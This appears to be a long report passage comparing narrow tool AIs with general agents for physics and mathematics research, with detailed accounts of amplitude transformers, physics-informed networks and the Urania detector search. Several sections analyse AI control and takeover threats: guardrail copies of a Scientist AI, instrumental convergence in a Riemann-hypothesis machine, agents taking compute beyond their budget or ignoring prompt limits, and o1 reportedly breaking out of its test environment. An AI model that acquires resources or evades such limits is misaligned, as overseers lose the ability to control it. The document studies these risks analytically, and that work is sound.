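An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Suppose mathematicians ask it how likely it is that someone will prove a certain conjecture within a year. An answer of 10 per cent would lead few of them to try, making the actual chance 10 per cent, while an answer of 80 per cent would lead many to try, making it 80 per cent. With these invented figures, either answer would be correct if given, so whatever determines which one the AI gives also determines how many mathematicians spend the year on the conjecture.

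In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to assume that its answer will have no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The system then doesn't have to choose between answers that would each come true if people read them, but its answer may be wrong once people do read it. A second copy of the system could judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

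The 2026 paper has the system treat releasing an answer as an event whose effects it can predict. If each of several answers would become true because it was released, ordinary software outside the network chooses between them by a rule that people have audited, such as preferring the one least likely to lead to harm. The software also withholds an answer if the predicted increase in risk is too large.

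A system scored on its long-run accuracy might raise its score by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues block this by training on fixed data and by forbidding developers to choose between versions based on how their predictions turned out after release.

Most questions in mathematics and fundamental physics don't have self-fulfilling answers, because announcing an answer can't change the value of an amplitude's coefficient or make a false conjecture true. Answers can be self-fulfilling when researchers ask which project will succeed or what their rivals will do, and a STEM AI would have too little information about people to answer such questions well.

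### Experiments and agents

Scientists also have to choose experiments, and critics argue that this is already a form of planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can choose an experiment by calculating which one is likely to provide the most information. In the invented example above, the system is unsure whether the cause is a new particle or a detector fault, an uncertainty of about 0.97 bits in information theory. Trying a second detector would reduce that uncertainty by about 0.59 bits on average, while running the first detector again would not reduce it if both theories predict the same reading.

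They propose training a separate network to suggest informative experiments. During training, the system draws an experiment, a theory and a simulated result, and estimates how much the result would reveal about which theory is right. A guardrail screens out dangerous suggestions, and people choose which of the remaining experiments to carry out.

This answers only part of the objection. By the 2025 paper's definition, the experiment generator has a preference for experiments that reveal more. That preference is much less worrying because the generator learns from simulations and cannot run anything itself. But picking the most informative next experiment falls far short of planning a research programme, where a group may spend years building an instrument before it learns anything. People would still do that planning in this scheme.

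Someone could easily hand the planning over to a machine by putting the Scientist AI in a simple harness. Bengio and colleagues describe a harness that repeatedly queries the AI about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next query.

Their main technical defence is a guardrail, another copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the harm each answer or action could do and blocks the risky ones. It must be at least as capable as the system it guards. They don't claim this is enough, and also call for laws and international treaties. The 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse from its guarantee. Someone who stole the network could run it without the guardrail, so the safety of a Scientist AI depends partly on who has a copy.

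STEM AI and microscope AI could be turned into agents in much the same way. An agent built on a STEM AI would be bad at manipulating people but might be very good at designing weapons. The safeguard for a microscope AI is its owners' decision never to run the network for its answers, and they could reverse that decision at any time.

All three proposals face the objection that agents will outperform them. Hubinger replies that this depends on what people need. If the main use of advanced AI is to develop new technology, microscope AI or STEM AI might be enough, but neither could compete at running a company. Physics and mathematics are therefore among the fields where such systems have the best chance.

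Bengio and colleagues argue that most research stays within one field, where a specialised system may be enough for now, and that developers could derive such systems from a broader Scientist AI. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that a predictor without goals can still be part of a system that searches databases and runs code. Separate software that people can read and audit would decide on those steps. They leave the design of such a system to future work and warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressures they want to avoid.

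LawZero would also have to match the leading companies' models in general ability. According to TRT World, Bengio said at the launch that he aimed to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the leading companies' scale. There is a strong economic argument for building general agents instead.

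## The case against relying on tools

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, makes that economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that developers and users keep finding reasons to give a tool more autonomy, partly because agents are worth more to their users and partly because acting makes a system more capable. Other critics think narrowness protects less than it seems to, because a machine with a single mathematical goal might do almost anything to reach it.

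### Why users prefer agents

People rarely want advice for its own sake. In Branwen's examples, a driver wants directions in order to arrive, and an investor wants stock tips in order to profit. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes into account the later effects of each recommendation. The work's lead author called the result YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

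As machines get faster, the steps done by a person also take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an amplitude calculation takes nine days of computing and one day of checking by a physicist (the figures are invented). Leaving out the physicist would save only a tenth of the time. If the computing becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes 1.09 days, nearly all of it checking. Leaving her out would then make the job about 12 times faster, and a group might prefer an agent that was somewhat worse at the calculation but needed no supervision.

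People may also stop adding much to what their tools can do alone. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and picked between their suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

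In research, unlike driving or trading, the user often wants only an answer. A physicist who gets the right coefficient from an amplitude transformer has no further action to take. The economic argument for agents applies better to large jobs. An open problem may take thousands of attempts, each with its own small program or partial proof, and few mathematicians would want to approve them one at a time.

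Branwen also quotes Nick Bostrom's argument that the economy contains too many tasks for developers to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. Research is an extreme case, since the next problem may need a method that nobody has built a tool for. Drexler's AI services would build the missing tools, but the service that builds them would have to be quite general.

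### Why acting may make a system more capable

Branwen argues that agents would give better answers than tools, even if people wanted only answers. He treats learning and calculation as a series of decisions, and thinks a system that learns to make them will usually beat one whose engineers fixed them in advance. A network can select which parts of its input to focus on, how long to work on a hard case, and which examples it would learn most from during training. Another program can search for a better network design.

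A system can also choose what to try next in its environment. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. AlphaGo then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that had never appeared in human games.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Suppose a physicist wants to find the temperature at which a material changes state, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. She would need roughly a thousand measurements at random temperatures. If she instead measures at the middle of the remaining range each time, every result rules out half of it, and ten measurements are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, an error of ε, as a fraction of the range, takes about 1/ε random measurements but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. This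 is a toy problem, and for more ordinary experimental designs Branwen mentions gains of 50 per cent or more.

He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does, because the agent can always choose to only answer. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for its exploration to pay off.

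Those conditions limit the proof a good deal. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". LLMs get most of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, before anyone trains them to act. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which one a physics group could afford to build this year. It also doesn't show whether a system should be narrow or general, because agents can be narrow too, as AlphaGo and AlphaProof are.

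Branwen also defines an action so broadly that the amplitude transformer already acts when it decides how much weight to give each symbol. Nobody will lose control of a network because it makes decisions of that kind. Actions outside the network, such as buying computing time or running a real experiment, are different, and a laboratory can reserve those decisions for people while leaving the internal ones to the machine, as in Bengio's plan for choosing experiments.

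### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that rely on expert knowledge.

In chess, researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and eventually gets in the way.

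Sutton argues against writing human expertise into a system by hand. He does not predict that general models will replace specialised ones. The winning programs in chess and Go could each play only one game. The amplitude transformer is also narrow, but it learns from examples, so his argument supports its approach.

A better reason to expect general models to pull ahead is that they have more data to learn from. A specialised system benefits from extra computation only while its field supplies new training data, and a system trained on coefficients from physics, for example, has only a limited number of known ones to learn from. Formal mathematics may be an exception, because a prover can generate new proof attempts indefinitely and check them with the proof checker Lean, so it could keep improving without learning about any other subject.

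In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) reprinted Sutton's essay and asked which problems its lesson applies to, but left the question open. Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success and plenty of data or games to learn from, which much of theoretical physics lacks.

The lesson also concerns the long run, since Sutton expects massively more computation to arrive over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". A group that needs one result within three years could fully agree with him and still build its own knowledge into its tools, much as particle physicists gained a few years by using FORM.

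### What a planning tool has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky had criticised, replied in 2012 that a tool might turn out to be the best design for advanced AI, but that it was not a simple or obviously safe one. He argued that nearly all the difficulty and much of the danger lie in working out the best action, which a tool has to do just as an agent does.

No program can examine every possible plan, so it has to search selectively and settle for a good one. Which plan it finds depends on details of the search that the user never sees. Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. Counting the moves in a proposed solution is easy, but by his account researchers took 30 years to get from the puzzle to a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They had to discover deep structure in the problem and write new kinds of software to exploit it.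 A tool that outdid them would also have to do original research, which would make it much more powerful than a route planner. Mathematicians who want help with open problems are asking for such a tool.

Explaining a tool's recommendations to its user is also hard. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, chose a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could require explanations that people find convincing, but the tool's search might then favour convincing explanations over true ones.

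This objection is much weaker in mathematics than in physics, because Lean can verify a proof that no person understands, and no comparable software can verify a proposed physical theory.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that software naturally gives advice, pointing out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. Branwen doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is only a tool. Google presumably keeps testing changes on users to increase traffic to the service, and so many drivers follow its routes that it alters the congestion it measures.

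A planning tool might even recommend that it be allowed to act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short argument by Stuart Armstrong, describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, so if it is smarter than its owner, the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without deceiving anyone, and a mathematician might sensibly accept advice to run the system unattended overnight.

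### A machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says, roughly, that the number of primes up to x never differs from a refined version of Gauss's formula by much more than √x. A research version of Claude recently made progress on a related problem, but the hypothesis is no closer to a solution, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. A single value of x with too large an error would disprove the hypothesis. But if the hypothesis is true, a machine searching for such a value will never finish, no matter how many computers are added.

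Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is usually credited with suggesting that a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the idea to him, while *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry, says only that it "possibly originates" with him. In the wiki's version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

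In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that people who let a servant, human or program, choose how to reach a goal expose themselves to accidents. The more methods the servant may use, he wrote, the greater the chance that it has misread the goal and that nobody notices in time. He thought the greatest risk would come from goal-achieving programs that could make themselves more powerful.

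Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims. A machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis and one told to make as many paper clips as possible would both benefit from controlling Earth's resources, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. People therefore can't infer much about what an agent might do from the subject of its goal.

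But a system with a narrow goal can still be general. The Riemann machine's only goal is to prove one theorem, yet to seize the world's resources it would have to understand power stations, chip factories and the people defending them, which would make it about as general as a system could be.

The argument assumes that a system chooses actions by how well they serve its goal. It also requires that the system have a model of the world that includes computers and people, be able to act on that world, and benefit from more resources without limit. Research systems differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

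| System | Models the wider world | Can act on it | Gains from resources without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that outputs one integer | No | No | No |
| Prover confined to Lean | No | No | Possibly, on open problems |
| Chat model answering one question | Yes | Only through its reader | No |
| Long-running mathematics agent with code and network access | Yes | Yes | Depends on its task and budget |

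The amplitude transformer belongs in the top row. Once it is trained, extra machines would let physicists run it on more problems but would not improve any of its answers.

Bostrom, in a passage that Branwen quotes, warns that software might plan its own search and find a plan that starts with acquiring computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. A search can produce such a plan only if its options include computers and people, which a narrow design can leave out. For example, a prover confined to Lean could benefit from more computing time on a hard theorem, but it searches only over proof steps.

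Extra computing power may keep helping a long-running agent for as long as it works on an open problem. The agent has learned about cloud computing and passwords from ordinary text and can contact other machines, so it could recognize the advantage of taking more computing power than its owners gave it. Whether it would try depends on its training.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think training pushes in that direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is much closer to Minsky's 1984 warning than to seizing the planet, since o1 found a means that its testers hadn't intended. A few such cases show that AI systems can do this, but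 not that they do it more as they improve.

### Rules, budgets and bounded tasks

Economic pressure to adopt agents doesn't make their adoption inevitable. Branwen himself writes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" it, although he expects the pressure to remain. In his examples, high-speed trading firms have largely removed people from trading decisions, but airlines still employ pilots even though he doubts that pilots make flying safer overall.

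*LLMs as a planning overhang* predicts that restricting agents while promoting language models as tools wouldn't stop people from building agents, because researchers love making things. Soon after OpenAI gave outside programmers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, one of them connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. The post suggests slowing down planning tools and speeding up agents, arguing that the first powerful agents will be more dangerous if excellent planning tools already exist for them to use. An amplitude transformer can't plan, so it would add almost nothing to that danger.

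Rules restricting agents would be hard to enforce in mathematics. A physics laboratory can control who uses its equipment, but a mathematician with a subscription to a general model can run an agent at home.

Limiting the task is more practical. Suppose each attempt at a lemma has an independent 10 per cent chance of success and Lean checks the result. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 44. After that, more computers add almost nothing, whereas they would keep adding results if the task were to prove as many theorems as possible.

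A fixed budget works best when the owner of the computers enforces it, because an agent can ignore a limit written into its prompt. Even with enforcement, an agent working on a very hard problem may run out of budget long before extra attempts stop being useful, which is when it would gain most from getting around the limit. Preventing this depends largely on computer security, which is easier to test than an agent's motives.

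### What evidence could settle

Experiments could test Branwen's practical claims but not his trivial proof, because the proof follows almost entirely from his definitions. If specialised tools kept solving more problems than general agents at the same cost, his argument about intelligence would matter little to research. His economic argument would look weak if researchers with agents kept approving each step themselves. Sutton's lesson implies that any lead based on built-in expertise should shrink as computation gets cheaper, and repeated comparisons on the same problems could show whether it does.

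Researchers can also test part of the argument about narrow goals by checking records of long-running agents for attempts to get computing time or access that nobody gave them. They can then see whether these attempts are more common on open-ended tasks than on bounded ones. Frequent attempts would support the argument, but finding none would be less informative, because the Riemann machine is supposed to be far more capable than any agent researchers have observed.

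## Specialised systems in physics and how they work

The case for narrow tools depends on whether they can make discoveries. Physicists have used them for work well beyond routine calculation. A transformer trained on some parts of scattering amplitudes has predicted other parts. Neural networks have found new solutions to fluid equations from the equations alone, and a search program called Urania has designed new kinds of gravitational-wave detector using a simulator. How much of this counts as discovery depends partly on what people had to know beforehand.

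### Amplitudes as a language

Amplitude calculations quickly become unmanageable as the Feynman diagrams gain loops, which stand for particles that exist only during the collision. Each further loop makes the result more precise but adds a huge number of diagrams. In quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons, physicists have reached two loops for one process that produces a Higgs boson. Lance Dixon and three colleagues reached eight loops in 2022 for its closest equivalent in planar N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, using a method called the bootstrap that avoids adding up diagrams. Physicists write down every term the answer could contain, then use exact relations between the terms to work out the coefficients.

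A result with L loops is a list of words, each 2L letters long, in an alphabet of six letters from a to f. Every letter stands for a particular combination of the particles' energies and momenta, and every word has a whole-number coefficient. Physicists call the whole list the symbol. At one loop it is

−2 (bd + ce + af + bf + cd + ae)

The other 30 two-letter words, such as ab, have a coefficient of zero. The symbol encodes how the amplitude changes as the momenta change, and physicists can convert it back into an ordinary function, apart from some constants that they recover separately. The one-loop function is

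2 [Li₂(1 − bc) + Li₂(1 − ca) + Li₂(1 − ab)]

where Li₂(x) is minus the integral of ln(1 − t)/t from 0 to x. The symbol grows quickly with the number of loops.

| Loops | Letters per word | Possible words | Words with a nonzero coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,296 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 million | 263,880 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.2 billion | 4.9 million |
| 7 | 14 | 78 billion | 93 million |
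| 8 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 1.7 billion |

Simple rules account for most of the zeros. For instance, a word in which a and d are neighbours always has a coefficient of zero. At eight loops these rules still leave 3.4 billion words.

Other relations connect the coefficients of several words. If four words are identical except for one pair of neighbouring letters, which is ab, ac, ba or ca, the coefficients of the ab and ac words must have the same sum as those of the ba and ca words. In one five-loop example the coefficients are 72, −88, −72 and 56, so both sums are −16. Each extra loop brings about four times as many unknown coefficients and four times as many equations, so solving them takes at least sixteen times as much computation. Cai and colleagues, including Dixon and François Charton of Meta, expected the bootstrap to become impractical beyond about nine loops.

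In 2024 they tested whether a transformer could learn the coefficients instead. In their first experiment, they trained it on part of a known symbol and tested it on words they had held back. At five loops they trained on 163,880 words, 62 per cent of those with nonzero coefficients, and the best network got 99.5 per cent of the other 100,000 right. At six loops they trained on 98 per cent of the nonzero words and reached 99.3 per cent accuracy. The network learned the size of a coefficient long before its sign. For a while at six loops, it got more than 95 per cent of the sizes right, but its accuracy on signs was no better than chance.

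These scores slightly overstate the network's ability. Swapping certain letters leaves the amplitude unchanged, so most words have several related words with the same coefficient, and some of a test word's related words could easily have been in the training data. Cai and colleagues also trained larger networks on a compressed symbol without these duplicates, and still reached 99 per cent at both six and seven loops. But these networks needed a lot of data. When trained on 1 million of the 7.3 million compressed seven-loop words, the best one reached only 78 per cent.

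The second experiment tested whether the network could predict six-loop coefficients from five-loop ones. Removing two letters from a word gives a "parent" word one loop order lower. The two-loop word aacf, for example, has six parents: cf, af, ac, af, ac and aa. Their one-loop coefficients are 0, −2, 0, −2, 0 and 0. A six-loop word has 66 parents, and the network's input was only their coefficients, not the word itself. After training on 757,500 examples, it predicted 98.1 per cent of 10,000 others correctly. It did equally well with only 21 of the parents.

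This is the more interesting result, because it suggests that a formula connects one loop order to the next. Cai and colleagues could not extract the formula from the network. They were more successful in interpreting a network they had trained on the words themselves. Its internal representation placed the six letters roughly at the corners of an octahedron, which reflects a symmetry of the amplitude that physicists already knew about. In 2025, several of the same physicists published a further paper on recurrent features of these amplitudes. According to Velie and colleagues, it extended the list of exact relations, and some relations that hold at every loop order fix a small share of the coefficients in advance.

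The 2024 experiments added no new coefficients to the amplitude, since people had already calculated every one the network predicted. To be useful at a new loop order, the network would first need a large part of the answer. A network trained only on five loops got at most 3 per cent of six-loop coefficients right, and some of its answers were strings of plus signs instead of numbers. Even 99 per cent accuracy is not enough for physics, because it would mean almost a million errors in the 93 million nonzero coefficients at seven loops.

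Velie and colleagues reduced both problems in September 2026 by building the exact relations into the search. Their method borrows from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The search starts with a small set of known coefficients and uses the relations to calculate as many others as it can. It then picks a word whose coefficient would settle several others, and the transformer proposes likely values. The program tries one, works out the consequences and continues. If the consequences break a relation, that line of search ends, like a lost game.

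They tested this on the five-loop symbol in a compact form with 12,543 words. Given as little as 5 per cent of the words, the program filled in all the rest, and the result matched the known answer apart from a cyclic relabelling of the letters. The fairest comparison is with Cai and colleagues, who used 62 per cent at five loops but worked with the uncompressed symbol.

Much of the improvement comes from mathematics that people supplied. The known coefficients and the relations settled about 70 per cent of the words before the search began. Early in the search, the relations added about three coefficients for each one the transformer proposed, and the transformer became the main source of coefficients only towards the end. Velie and colleagues varied the number of known coefficients but not the network, so their test doesn't show how well the relations and the search would have done with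 a worse network or none.

The program by Cai and colleagues also only reconstructed a result from 2022. Anthropic released a nine-loop result six days after their paper was submitted. Cai and colleagues say their own approach needs much less computing power but has yet to work at nine loops. At an unknown loop order, physicists could check a proposed symbol against the exact relations and then against a separate prediction for a physical limit, which is strict enough to leave only one possible answer. The program can solve nothing else, though Cai and colleagues think the approach would extend easily to similar amplitudes in the same theory. They expect QCD to be harder because its amplitudes have a messier structure.

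### Networks trained to satisfy an equation

A physics-informed neural network serves as a candidate solution to an equation. It takes a position as input and outputs, for example, the speed of a fluid there. Researchers train the network until its outputs satisfy the equation, so they don't need a large set of known answers.

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) used such networks in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* to study whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the slope of its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question is still open for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with internal friction, and an answer would win a million-dollar prize. The team of university mathematicians and Google DeepMind researchers worked on simpler equations.

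Burgers' equation, the simplest example in the paper, shows how the method works. It describes a fluid in which every part keeps its own speed:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0

Fast fluid catches up with slow fluid ahead of it, and the slope of the speed becomes infinite. A simulation that moves forward in time has trouble near that moment, which we can call t = 1, because the numbers grow without limit. But some solutions keep the same shape as they shrink and steepen, so mathematicians can remove time from the problem by rescaling. They write u = (1 − t)^λ U(y), where y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ), and the equation becomes

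−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U) U′ = 0

The task is now to find a fixed shape U and the number λ that goes with it. Smooth solutions of the right kind exist only for λ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

For any candidate U, the left-hand side at a point y comes to some number r(y), called the residual. An exact solution has a residual of zero everywhere. The core of the loss, the score that training tries to reduce, is therefore the average squared residual over many points:

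loss = (1/N) Σ r(yᵢ)² + further penalties

A further penalty makes the residual smooth, so that the network can't satisfy the equation only at the points where it is tested. Another fixes the value of U at a chosen point, because otherwise the network could reach zero loss by outputting zero everywhere.

Wang and colleagues were looking for unstable singularities, the kind mathematicians expect the Navier–Stokes equations without boundaries to have, if any exist. The slightest change in the starting conditions sends the fluid away from such a singularity, and so do the rounding errors in an ordinary simulation. The rescaled problem does not involve time, so errors cannot grow.

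The paper reports new solutions for three equations. The team improved two known solutions of the Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid motion, and found a second unstable one. They found one stable and three unstable solutions of the equation for a fluid in porous rock. For the Boussinesq equations, which model atmospheric flows, they confirmed a stable solution and found three unstable ones and a less certain fourth. With a boundary present, the Boussinesq equations closely match a symmetric case of the Euler equations, which describe a three-dimensional fluid without friction.

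The largest residual for most solutions was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. For the two known CCF solutions it was about 10⁻¹³, close to the computer's rounding error. To get it that low, the team trained one network until it stopped improving, then trained a second to predict the first's remaining error.

In these searches, people chose the equations, did the rescaling, and built the expected symmetries and behaviour at great distances into the network. They also replaced the usual training method with a more exact one that needs more computation, which was practical because the networks had only thousands or tens of thousands of weights. They based some of the design on the networks' results. Early runs suggested that the porous-rock and Boussinesq solutions fall to zero near the origin faster than symmetry requires, so the mathematicians built this into the next version, which made training more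 stable.

A small residual doesn't prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Proof needs a further argument, usually one in which a computer tracks the largest possible rounding error at every step. For example, Wang and others used a network to find the stable Boussinesq profile, and Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou later established the result rigorously. According to the 2025 paper, a proof for the first unstable CCF solution is still in preparation.

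The team also checked each unstable solution by calculating the ways a small disturbance could grow. The first unstable solution had one, the second had two, and so on, as the theory predicts.

A follow-up two months later showed that a solution with a small residual can still have a larger error. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the porous-rock equation from different random starting weights. All had residuals of about 10⁻⁶, but their solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴ on average because training had concentrated on one very steep region at the expense of the rest. The second unstable CCF solution also has a steep region. Giving that region less weight in training helped, while the obvious remedy of giving it more weight didn't work and could even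 make the solution worse.

The improved method reduced the residual of the second unstable CCF solution to about 10⁻¹³ and changed its λ from 0.4703 to 0.4713. The correction is small, but the first paper had reported the old value with a residual of only 10⁻⁷. The new method also confirmed a fourth unstable porous-rock solution, with λ close to 0.2. The first paper's formula for these values, λₙ ≈ 1/(1.1459n + 0.9723), gives 0.18 for n = 4, so it was a useful guide to where to look but is not exact.

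These networks have a much stronger claim to discovery than the amplitude transformer, because they found previously unknown solutions. It is less clear that finding them required neural networks. In *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026) also reduced the residual, but used ordinary polynomials, each covering a small region, instead of a network. They computed the first unstable CCF solution in 13 seconds, with residuals below 10⁻¹². Wang and colleagues needed about three hours on the same type of chip to reach 10⁻⁸.

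But Yang and colleagues started with values of λ for the CCF and Boussinesq equations from earlier work, including the neural-network search. Their method also found λ by itself to within a millionth on Burgers' equation, where the correct values are simple fractions, but they left a systematic study for later. Networks may therefore be most useful for finding a solution for the first time, and classical methods may be more useful once mathematicians know where to look. Wang and colleagues never claimed that their method was fast, and they warned against treating it as a general equation solver.

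In one sense these are the narrowest systems in the report, because each trained network contains only one solution of one equation. The method is broader, and the follow-up also applied it to the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes a quite different kind of wave. But every new equation needs a newly trained network, and usually a mathematician who knows enough about the solution to design that network.

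### A search through possible detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. The American detector LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending it down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes the light when the two beams meet again. Additional mirrors make the signal stronger. Physicists worked out this arrangement over several decades, but they have tried only a few alternatives.

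*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better detector designs. One laser and ten mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and each arrangement has its own reflectivities, distances and other settings to adjust. Testing the arrangements one by one would take far too long.

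Krenn and colleagues avoided this by designing a single template that contains a vast number of arrangements. The template is a square grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through has no effect, so changing a few numbers can add or remove parts. Choosing an arrangement then means adjusting up to 187 numbers for a three-by-three grid, or up to 463 for a five-by-five one. One set of values reproduces Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO.

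Urania, a program that designs detectors, begins with thousands of mostly random settings. It runs 1,000 searches in parallel, each making small changes to the settings that increase the simulated detector's sensitivity. It usually picks promising designs but sometimes tries poorer ones to avoid getting stuck. It also removes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, mostly because the simulator was slow.

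Urania isn't a neural network and doesn't learn from examples. The 2023 paper calls the method artificial intelligence, but another abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, on the NeurIPS conference website, describes it more exactly as "an intelligent computational strategy". Urania still belongs in a comparison of narrow and general systems because it proposes ideas that experts hadn't considered, which is what people hope research AI will do.

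The team compared the results with Voyager after adjusting more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so a design could outperform it only through a better arrangement, not just better settings. The paper reports 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, although its counts for the individual targets add up to 59. The table below gives the largest predicted gain in sensitivity for each target.

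| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Gain over adjusted Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

These are the best gains within each range, and the average gains can be much lower, such as 1.6 for supernovae. Even a moderate gain can matter a lot to astronomers, because a detector that is four times as sensitive can detect sources four times as far away, and so covers 64 times the volume of space. For neutron-star mergers, Krenn and colleagues calculated an average gain of 4.1 and up to 68.7 times as many observations. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a more promotional account by the Caltech side of the project, puts the increase in volume at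 about 50 times.

All of these figures come from a simulator called Finesse, so the designs' reliability depends on the simulation. When the team tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies, which would have been useless in practice. Testing 100 frequencies fixed this. The main comparison also left out thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. The team later found that the simplified designs with short cavities had "unacceptably high" thermal noise, so it had to optimise them again with longer cavities. To get the full low-frequency benefit of the general-purpose design, engineers would still need better coatings than the study assumed. Caltech Experimental Gravity adds that some beam splitters would have to match their intended reflectivity to within about 0.1 per cent.

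Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the designs by hand and worked out what each part did. Unlike LIGO, all three, and most of the other designs they examined, use two lasers to feed the arms separately and a beam splitter at the corner to combine the light. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one of 152 watts. Keeping two lasers exactly synchronised may be too hard with present technology, but engineers could split the light of a single laser instead.

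The general-purpose design reduces noise at low frequencies in much the same way as a scheme that physicists had already published. The supernova design is more original. It sends light through a short cavity with mirrors that weigh only ten grams, so the beam's pressure can move them. In the simulation, this makes the signal about 1,000 times stronger but adds little noise. Physicists already knew about such "optical springs", and Krenn and colleagues describe this one as a new generalisation of the idea. They found the neutron-star design the hardest to understand, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity.

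That leaves most of the 50 designs without a comparable explanation. The team published them all in an online "zoo" for others to study. Hanks wrote in The Debrief that many of the tricks were still somewhat baffling, and quoted Krenn as saying that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". An unexplained design is less of a problem than an unexplained theory, because engineers could in principle build it and measure how well it works. But they are unlikely to spend the money on a kilometre-scale instrument without knowing why it should work, so the designs still need to be explained.

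Urania can only adjust the numbers in its template. Astronomers can use it for a different event by changing the range of frequencies, but it can't design a telescope. Krenn and colleagues think the same approach could produce other instruments, such as dark-matter detectors, wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. People would first have to write a new template for each kind of instrument and decide what a good design is. Krenn and a co-author (2025) have since presented a faster simulator for gravitational-wave detectors, which calculates directly how each setting affects the result instead of running the simulation again for each one. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch proposes a further search and argues that such methods have different biases from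 human experts'.

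## Specialised systems in mathematics and how they work

Some specialised systems in mathematics look for patterns in data, some write programs that search for better constructions, and others look for proofs that the proof checker Lean will accept. Nobody will know for certain how well Urania's detectors work until engineers build one, but mathematicians can often check results without building anything. They can prove that a pattern always holds or check a construction point by point, though how far anyone can trust the result depends on what the check covers.

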